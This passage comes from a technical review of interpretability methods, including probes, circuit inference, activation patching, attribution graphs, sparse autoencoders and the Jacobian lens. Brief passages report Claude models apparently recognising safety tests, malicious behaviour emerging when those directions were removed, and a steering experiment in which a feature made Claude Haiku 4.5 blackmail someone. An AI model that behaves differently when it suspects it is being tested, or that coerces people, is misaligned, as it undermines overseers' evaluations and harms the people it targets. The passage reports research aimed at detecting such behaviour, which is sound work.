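The probe needs about 690,000 operations per token, or 0.0015% of what Beam needs, but its effect on the service was larger. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the model's four chips, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth chip for the probe reduced the loss of output to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware. Part of the delay comes from holding back each token until its score is ready. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that lets the operator run a probe either in step with the model, so that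 it can stop a response before the next token, or separately, which adds no delay but may flag a problem too late.

### Inferring a circuit by regression

Probes look for properties that a researcher has named in advance. CircuitLasso, which Yin and colleagues introduced in June 2026, instead tries to work out from recordings which components depend on which others. It treats each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components:

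xⱼ ≈ sum over earlier components i of Aᵢⱼ xᵢ.

The weight Aᵢⱼ measures how strongly component i helps to predict component j. The program chooses the weights that minimise

total squared prediction error + λ × sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

The second term is the lasso penalty, which gives the method its name. It shrinks every weight and sets weak ones to exactly zero. If the predictors are uncorrelated and each is scaled to length 1, the penalty moves every weight toward zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.2, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.7 and a weight of 0.05 becomes zero. The connections with non-zero weights form the proposed circuit.

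A correlation between two components doesn't show which one influences the other, but the order of computation in a transformer does. CircuitLasso fixes every weight from a later layer to an earlier one at zero, and within a layer it places attention before the MLP. This determines the direction of every possible connection but not whether the connection exists, since two components may vary together because both respond to the same word. The regression can account for that word's influence only if the recorded activations include whatever carries the information from it.

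Yin and colleagues found a link between two features in GPT-2 small that they regard as spurious. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature in the next layer for words ending in "-self". The researchers suspect that the two kinds of word often appeared in the same sentences.

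The method also assumes linear relationships, although attention, normalisation and MLPs are nonlinear. Yin and colleagues argue that a real dependency will generally still produce a non-zero weight. An exception is when one component takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square. The second depends entirely on the first, but the best-fitting straight line is flat, so the weight is zero. CircuitLasso also averages each activation over all the tokens in a prompt, so it can't show at which position a component matters.

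Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with EAP and EAP-IG on the IOI task and on 16 models from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. The score is the total number of missing and spurious connections, so lower is better.

| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average run time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
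| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, non-linear version | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and nearly as accurate by this measure, averaging 2.3 errors per circuit compared with 2.2 for EAP-IG. But the 16 synthetic circuits have only 3.3 connections each on average, so a program that returned no connections would average 3.3 errors. In an average circuit, CircuitLasso found 40% of the true connections and EAP-IG found 49%, so both missed more than half. CircuitLasso found no true connections in four of the 16 circuits, compared with one for EAP-IG, but it added slightly fewer spurious connections.

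CircuitLasso's speed advantage may not carry over to large models. It needs no backward passes, but the number of weights it has to fit grows with the square of the number of components. Using a formula from Yin and colleagues, CircuitLasso would be faster than EAP-IG only on prompts longer than about 2,200 tokens, if it were applied to the attention and MLP outputs in all 80 of Chinchilla's layers with about 1,000 rounds of fitting. The formula assumes that EAP-IG calculates one gradient, and using the usual five would lower the threshold to about 440 tokens. For single neurons, CircuitLasso would have to fit 3.4 trillion weights, which would take about 7 terabytes to store.

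They traced circuits across layers only in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest model they tested, at 9 billion parameters, they used the regression to select features at a single layer for a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies. In the training data, a person's profession could be inferred from their gender, so they set the selected features that responded to gender to zero. Choosing the features took 107 seconds, against 908 for a method based on interventions, and the classifier was slightly more accurate. This use of CircuitLasso amounts to training a sparse linear probe, so the result is evidence that such probes are fast and useful, but not that CircuitLasso can trace a circuit in a model this large.

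Yin and colleagues say that the method recovers a "dependency skeleton", a map of which components depend on which, and that the weights rank connections without measuring the size of causal effects. They do not claim to recover the complete causal graph, because the residual stream carries information that the regression leaves out.

They ran some interventions on the GPT-2 small circuits. When they removed features from the model itself, the circuits performed about as well as those from the intervention-based method. They tested individual connections only within the regression, by setting weights to zero and recalculating its prediction. This shows which connections affect the regression's prediction. A researcher would have to patch those connections in the model to find out whether they also affect GPT-2.

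## Information that is present and information that is used

An accurate probe of a model's recorded activations shows that they contain information about some property. That information may have no effect on the model's output, so the recordings alone don't show that the property helps to explain what the model does.

The conclusion is valid, but it only limits what a probe can prove. If models used nearly everything that a probe can find, an accurate probe would still be good evidence of use. To test whether they do, three studies from 2026 decoded information and then replaced or removed it.

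### Examples in a prompt

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. For example, after five pairs such as "cat" and "CAT", the model should write the next word in capitals. The paper tests Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight tasks, including capitalizing a word, repeating a word, doubling a number and naming an antonym. At the last token of the examples, a simple probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

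They then replaced the activation at that token with its average over ten prompts for a different task. If the model had depended on this activation alone, it should have switched tasks, but it didn't at any of the 28 layers. Setting the activation to zero at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%.

Replacing the activations of all the example tokens together at layer 8 gave a very different result. On prompts that called for repeating a word, activations from the capitals task made the model write capitals in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the tokens of the example answers worked nearly as well, at 94%, while replacing only the example inputs had no effect.

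So the model did use the information that the probe had found. Each example carried a copy, and changing one copy left the others in place, so patching a single position was more misleading here than probing. But the probe didn't show at which layers the model used the information. It was still 100% accurate at layer 20, although patching all the examples had almost no effect by layer 16, so the model had apparently stopped using the information in those tokens by then.

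The 96% also comes from a favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 pairs the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Adding a full stop to the capitalised answers prevented any transfer. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples carry a template for the form of the answer, not an abstract description of the task. The probe could not have shown this, because either kind of information would distinguish the eight tasks.

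### Spatial reasoning in multimodal models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether models trained on both images and text use image-related directions when they reason about space in words. They subtracted the average representation of images from the average representation of text, which gave a direction v of length 1. They then removed it while the model answered questions that contained no images:

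new activation = activation − (activation · v) v.

One set of questions described a series of moves and asked whether they led back to the start. A control set asked the model to evaluate logical expressions.

In Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta, the probe and the intervention gave consistent results. At layer 5, a probe using only an activation's position along v distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with 100% accuracy. Removing v at that layer lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 made no difference.

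Even here, the probe only narrowed the search. The probe averaged 98% accuracy along the same direction over layers 7 to 15, and a probe on the whole activation scored 100% at all 32 layers, because the two tasks use different words. Part of the drop may also come from replies that answered neither yes nor no, since Chameleon-7B scored only 42% on navigation to begin with, less than guessing between the two would give.

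In BAGEL, a ByteDance model with separate paths for understanding and generating images, a probe along the direction for the understanding path distinguished the tasks with 73% accuracy at layer 27, clearly better than random directions. But removing that direction from layers 21 to 27 did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing 16 directions at once lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on control tasks. The spatial information may be mixed with things the model needs for every task, so these results do not show that it is unused.

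Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite mismatch. A probe on the direction whose removal had a strong effect distinguished the tasks with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. A researcher who chose directions by probe accuracy would have missed it. But the comparison is loose, because the probe had to separate navigation from logic, and removing the direction had little effect on navigation in this model. Removal instead reduced accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81% to 53%.

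The clearest sign of information that a model did not use in its answers came from another model, Emu3. A probe of its activations predicted whether a route ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Emu3 answered only 12 to 18% of the same navigation questions correctly.

### Hidden steps in latent reasoning models

Latent reasoning models do some of their reasoning without writing it out, by feeding internal vectors, called latent thoughts, back into the network as input. Earlier researchers decoded these vectors and found what looked like reasoning. In Coconut, a model that solved puzzles about paths through a graph, the decoded probabilities seemed to spread over several paths and then settle on the right one. In another model, CODI, the decoded vectors often matched the intermediate results of arithmetic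 problems.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same patterns in a control model. The control follows Coconut's training schedule but uses fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so it never feeds its vectors back. It showed the same search-like pattern on graphs, and its tokens matched intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. The patterns are therefore poor evidence for the mechanisms that researchers inferred from them.

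They then removed the thoughts, or the control's learned tokens, when testing the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with learned tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut solved the graph puzzles just as well without the thoughts that seemed to show it searching. On arithmetic, removing its thoughts reduced its accuracy by more than three quarters.

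Removing a model's latent thoughts shows whether it can do without them, but a model that can may still use them when they are present. Aswal and colleagues therefore also restored thoughts from one problem while the model worked on another. On graph puzzles, this recovered none of the original output. On arithmetic, in both Coconut and CODI, restoring a single thought recovered a little of the output, and restoring all of them recovered much more. They conclude that the thoughts' influence is a matter of degree. The main experiments used GPT-2 small, so they provide little evidence about how a large latent reasoning model would behave.

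### How patching can mislead

Interventions have a similar gap between evidence and conclusion. A patch shows that changing an activation in a particular way changed the output. It doesn't follow that the model normally produces its output by the same mechanism, or that an activation with no measured effect plays no part in producing it.

Single patches miss the effects of backup components, just as they miss the effects of the copies of the task in Cheng and Zhang's prompts. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when one layer is disabled, later layers compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Models therefore develop this redundancy without any training that obviously encourages it.

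Patches can also insert values that the rest of the model would not normally receive. Zhang and Nanda examined this in GPT-2 small using the indirect object task, where certain heads find the right name and copy it to the output. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 58% of their attention. When the experimenters swapped one name for another, the heads attended just as strongly to the new answer. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

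Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name-copying heads brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had also disrupted something else, so an experimenter who relied on noise would underestimate the effect of the restored heads.

Patching only one direction of an activation carries a further risk, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates with a tiny network. An input x gives three hidden units the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output.

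Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1, where the units are (1, 0, 1), and patches in values from x = 3, where they are (3, 0, 3). The researcher replaces only the part that lies along the diagonal between the first two units. Half of the first unit's change spills over into the second:

- units after the patch: (2, 1, 1)
- output: 2 × 1 + 1 = 3

The patch makes the network behave as if its input were 3 by switching on a unit that is zero for every real input, so the result does not prove that the diagonal carries the input. One way to detect this problem is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch again. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

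Replacing both of the first two units completely also has no effect, because the change along the diagonal raises the output by 2 and the change along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

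Methods that learn which direction to patch tend to find such parts when their training rewards a larger effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, trains a direction so that patching it produces the other prompt's answer. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the DAS direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state at the same point, just before the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole state, which removed most of the excess.

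In the best-known case in a real model, patching a learned direction in one MLP scored 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP scored −8%. Researchers disagree about whether an unused pathway explains the difference. The comparison is worth making either way, because it needs only one more patch per prompt pair and no training.

Results also depend on which part of the prompt the experimenter changes. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the indirect object task, changing the second occurrence of the repeated name revealed only one of the three main name-copying heads. Changing the names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every method they tried. Both results can be right, since the first change mainly alters which name is repeated, while the second alters the names themselves. To find out what a component tracks, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing as little of the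 prompt as possible.

The choice of measure can hide a component. After the swap, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one head that works against the right answer lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold. The logit difference, which has no such floor, showed the head's effect clearly.

### Dead salmon

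In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

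The paper tested this for probes by comparing BERT, an older language model, with 100 copies whose weights were random. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. Layers with random weights still preserve much of the information about which words are in the text, and that can be enough for a probe to beat guessing.

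For causal methods, the paper relies on earlier studies in which circuit searches and attempts to match networks to algorithms also produced explanations of random networks. Patching results can still be correct, because a patch in a random network measures a real effect on that network's output. The mistake is to infer one particular algorithm from effects that many algorithms could produce.

A two-path example in the paper shows how this happens. Components A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A researcher who keeps only A and sets B to zero gets the right output every time, and so does one who keeps only B. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and the same size, so preferring the smaller one can't settle which is right. If the circuit containing only A were the full explanation, setting A to zero in the full network would make the output zero,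 but the output still follows the input. More varied interventions can therefore rule out explanations that have high faithfulness scores.

The paper's main proposal is that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should report how uncertain it is and work out whether the evidence singles it out or fits several rivals equally well. As one safeguard, they should also repeat the analysis on networks that lack the mechanism in question. These networks could have entirely random weights, a single randomised block or only part of their training. A simple test then gives the probability of a result at least this good by chance:

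p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper says these controls take little compute, which is truer for probes than for sweeps. Shuffling the labels reuses existing recordings and takes almost no extra compute. Recording 10,000 long examples from 20 randomised copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would take one H100 about 20 hours. Repeating a sweep of the residual stream on 20 copies would take about a week for a single prompt pair. The paper also acknowledges that the test is a low bar. Passing it shows that training made a difference, but not that the proposed explanation of that difference is correct.

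### Matching the claim to the evidence

If both kinds of method can mislead, the sensible rule is to ask what each result supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Pearl's ladder of causation to this question, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

- A probe that predicts refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer.
- A patch that changes how often the model refuses supports a claim about the effect of that change on the prompts tested. It does not establish that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new attacks.
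- A claim about why one particular attack succeeded needs counterfactual evidence about that prompt.

They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. A researcher can rerun any prompt with one activation changed, but it is hard to know which change to make. For example, researchers can test what the model would have done if it had recognised a request as harmful only once they know which activations amount to recognising harm.

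Joshi and colleagues also checked how well researchers' claims match their methods. In a pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. Overstatement also occurs in causal work. Papers on circuits had a higher rate than average, often because they described a patching result with a phrase like "the circuit", which implies that there is no other.

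The exact percentage is less reliable than the pattern. A language model assigned the labels, and the other models that repeated the labeling agreed with one another only moderately. The scoring also counted "encodes" as a strong causal claim, although many researchers use it to mean "can be decoded from". A more lenient reading of such conventions lowers the figure to 47%.

### Which uses need an intervention

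A reliable correlation is enough to detect a state, as when companies use probes to monitor for misuse. These probes don't need to pass the dead salmon test, because a probe that worked equally well on a random network would still catch harmful requests, though a simple classifier that reads the text might then do as well.

Explaining an answer requires an intervention, because the explanation is a claim about what produced the answer. Probes can help to decide where to intervene. Zhang and colleagues suggest first running a probe that takes little compute across all layers, then testing the layers where it does well. In Chameleon-7B, this would have cut the search roughly in half without losing the important layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the same approach would have favoured the wrong directions, so a poor probe result is not a good reason to rule out a candidate.

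An edit is an intervention, so researchers can test it without first proving that they have found the model's only mechanism, but they have to test the specific edit they intend to make. In Chameleon-7B, removing the image-related direction from the first eight layers lowered navigation accuracy by 22 points in one experiment, but strengthening it by 30% also lowered accuracy, by 15 points. An edit may also fail on other wordings, as did the edits to models' factual knowledge that Joshi and colleagues cite, which stopped working when the question was paraphrased.

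Recordings are enough to predict a model's behaviour as long as the model and its inputs stay much as they were when the recordings were made. Predicting what happens when something inside the model changes requires an intervention. For example, Coconut's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points without its thoughts, even though they had appeared to search a graph and so seemed essential to its accuracy.

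## Paying once for many explanations

A sweep has to start afresh on every prompt. After patching 2.6 million neurons on the Barcelona prompt, a researcher who turns to a prompt about Paris has to patch them all again. The alternative is to spend a lot of compute once, on a tool that makes each later explanation cheap. The number of prompts after which the tool has paid for itself is

break-even number = one-time cost / (cost per prompt without the tool − cost per prompt with it).

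As a made-up example, if a tool took 1,000 hours of chip time to build and cut the chip time per prompt from 12 hours to 2, it would save as much time as it took to build after 100 prompts.

Gradient estimates already rank every neuron using about as much compute as four forward passes, so trained tools can save almost no compute by replacing them. Trained tools therefore need another justification, such as breaking the computation into parts a person can understand.

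### Features in place of neurons

Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts than neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. For an activation x it computes

features = f(encoder × x)
reconstruction = decoder × features,

where f sets small values to zero. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on active features. The dictionary can hold many more features than x has entries, but only a few are active on any one token, and each adds its own fixed direction to the reconstruction. Researchers usually name a feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

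A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the explanations. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features passing along the same information. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features at layer 1.

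The merging can obscure how features interact. In the ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter explanation leaves it out.

### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one token on one prompt. Its nodes include the active features, the prompt's token embeddings and the output logits, and its edges are the direct effects of one node on another.

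To compute the edges, researchers first run the original model on the prompt, then hold its attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run. An attention head with fixed weights only mixes vectors in fixed proportions, so doubling a feature's output doubles what the head carries forward from it. Normalisation becomes division by a constant. The MLPs would still be nonlinear, but the transcoder has replaced them. Everything between one feature and the next is now addition and multiplication by constants, and

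edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If one source is active at 2.0 with a weight of 0.6, and another is active at 1.5 with a weight of −0.4, their edges are 1.2 and −0.6, so the target receives a total of 0.6. The target becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

Edge attribution patching also produces a number for each connection, but it estimates the effect of a change from the slope of a curve, so it can be badly wrong when the change is large. The edges of an attribution graph are exact for the frozen replacement model, but that model is itself an approximation and may not work the way the original does.

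The transcoder also reproduces each MLP's output imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back as an "error node", which affects later nodes but is itself unexplained. With these corrections, the replacement matches the original's output exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

One backward pass from a target gives the edges from every earlier node. With 235 active features per token, the average in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 features and up to a few million edges. Nobody can read a graph of that size, so a program prunes it. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

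A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on each other node over paths of every length. Suppose feature P supplies 60% of the input to Q, and Q supplies half the input to the logit. That path contributes 0.3, and a direct edge of 0.1 brings P's influence on the logit to 0.4. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes.

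### What the training costs

Ameisen and colleagues call the cost of training a cross-layer transcoder significant, but consider it justified because the tool then serves many prompts. A calculation for a model of Chinchilla's shape gives an idea of the scale. Suppose each of the 80 layers gets an ordinary transcoder with 131,072 features, trained on 4 billion tokens:

- running the model to record activations: 4 billion × 1.4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations
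- training transcoders with 172 billion parameters in all: 6 × 172 billion × 4 billion ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹ operations

The total, 4.7 × 10²¹, is 0.8% of what it took to train Chinchilla, or about four and a half months on one H100.

Cross-layer transcoders are much larger, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to, about 40 on average here. The same 10.5 million features would need 3.6 trillion parameters, 50 times as many as Chinchilla has. Training them in the same way would take about 15% of Chinchilla's training compute, though a program that skips inactive features could use less. Training Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024, also took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covers.

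With ordinary transcoders, a graph for the seven-token Barcelona prompt would need roughly 1,650 backward passes if about 235 features were active on each token. One H100 could run them in eight seconds, but it would need half a day to patch every neuron on that prompt. Compared with patching, the computation saved would make up for training the transcoders after about 260 such prompts. Using transcoders would never save computation over gradient estimates, because a single graph takes hundreds of times as much computation as estimating the effect of every neuron with gradients.

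### Checking a graph against the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. They usually take a group of related features, set each one to the negative of its normal value, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because Ameisen and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs over a range of layers during the intervention, which prevented knock-on effects within that range. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) concedes that direct effects within such a range are bound to match the graph, and treats changes in the model's output as the best evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention weights during their interventions, so those tests can't detect errors caused by freezing them. They usually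 tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect.

More systematic tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, so the predictions were much worse many layers later.

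The transcoders also miss much of the activity. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features. Without error nodes, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest prompts.

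Percentages of this kind can understate the damage. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted into a single layer usually predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits may require SAEs at several layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku

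Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to lead to "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

They tested the intermediate step by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Substituting places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the mechanism. An ordinary patch of the residual stream could also have changed the answer, but it would have replaced everything else stored at that position.

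Another graph gave evidence of planning. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. Steering the model towards "green" at the line break changed the last word, but doing so at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined.

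They estimate that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. If a researcher has to use a neuron sweep for the other three quarters, the transcoders break even after about 1,040 prompts instead of 260.

Attention causes many of the failures. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it chose "B" because a feature for the letter B was active on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that information determined the attention weights, which the graph takes as given. Lieberum and colleagues had made more progress on this kind of question in Chinchilla with 45 patches and close study of individual heads.

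A graph can also miss an important feature that has been switched off. For example, features for famous people suppress a "can't answer" feature, and a graph of active features omits it unless the researcher adds it by hand. On a garbled request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace why the model refused.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

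If features are the units a model computes with, they should help with practical jobs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether they help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. A detector built on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Detectors that combined around 20 features did well on the kinds of request they were trained on, but clearly worse than the linear probes on other kinds.

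Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe fitted to the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on new kinds of request than one fitted to the original activation, apparently because the SAE had discarded information the probe needed.

The test of SAEs as detectors was fair but narrow, because the team knew what it was looking for and had labels. SAEs can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, and the team did find them useful for spotting flaws in datasets. Still, a probe takes almost no compute to train, so a researcher who only wants a detector has little reason to train an SAE first.

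### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no second network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated a large number of gradients once and averaged them. For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂(final residual stream at position t′) / ∂(residual stream after layer ℓ at position t),

over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions where t′ is the same as t or later. The result is a square matrix of slopes. To read an activation x, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's final normalisation and final matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. If J_ℓ simply left x unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

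The averaging is meant to separate what an activation represents from its effect in a particular prompt. An activation for Texas may mainly raise the probability of "Austin" in a prompt about capitals, for instance, and of "boots" in a prompt about clothes. On average over many contexts, it should raise the probability of "Texas" most.

Each backward pass yields one row of the matrix for every layer at once. For a model of Chinchilla's shape, the matrix has 8,192 rows, so 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens would take 8.2 million backward passes, or 68 days on one H100. Once someone has fitted a lens to an open model, others can download the lens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes lenses for Qwen3.6-27B.

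Reading one layer then adds about 0.5% to the model's computation if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. To watch for a hundred words, an operator can combine the matrices for those words in advance and reduce this to about 0.001%. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the computation the lens requires, likewise found that monitoring with a small dictionary adds almost no computation.

The lens combines causal and correlational evidence. Its matrices come from gradients, so they contain causal information, though only for small changes and only on average. But a researcher who applies the lens to a new prompt doesn't intervene on the model. If "Texas" scores highly, activations like this one tend to make the model output "Texas" somewhere, but this activation may have had no effect on this particular answer.

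Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tested readings with patches. They measured how strongly an activation points along the directions for two words, then swapped the two strengths and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In safety evaluations of Claude models, words like "fake" and "fictional" sometimes scored highly, apparently because the model recognised a test. They also removed the directions for these words, which could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

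The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts with single-token names. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens finds the variables a model works with but reveals little about how the model computes them.

*J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer tested, whether the Jacobian lens used 30 text sequences or 150. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about Claude. Still, it suggests that anyone who fits a lens to a new model should compare it with the logit lens, which requires no fitting.

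Two revisions address the noise. *R-lens* applies the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation in the backward pass, much as RelP does for attribution patching, and gives clearer readings in early layers. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic, October 2026) adopts that change and also sorts the activations at each layer into clusters. It fits a separate matrix to each cluster and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so a reading takes no more computation than before. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens shows intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though Anthropic compares the format of these updates to a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting.

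Natural language autoencoders take more compute to run, because every reading requires generating a whole passage of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The description can express ideas that no single word covers, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't directly require descriptions to be true, and the researchers checked important ones by other methods.

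### Predicting which features will steer a model

A trained dictionary contains many features that look alike. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner give the example of a model that has to name the colour of grass. Two of the active features responded to text about green and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

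The two features differ in what they connect to. The first feeds features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second feeds features for colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They ranked each feature's connections by

weight × average(source activation × target activation) / average(target activation).

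The weight alone is a poor guide because, among millions of features, many pairs have large weights but are never active together. The average of the product is zero for these pairs, so they are excluded. Like the dictionary, these averages need to be computed only once.

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored each ranking 0 if the right feature came first and 1 if it came last, so guessing would average 0.5.

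| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.355 means that the right feature ranked 2.4th on average, compared with 2.8th using the activating texts alone and 3rd by guessing. The connections help, but there were only ten groups, and the ranking can't replace the steering experiment. Researchers can use it to choose which feature to try first. That was useful in a blackmail test of Claude Haiku 4.5, where several features seemed to concern desperation. Only one of them had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only that one made the model blackmail someone.

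*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method for interpreting a feature partly through its effects on later parts of the model.

### Doing without the substitute

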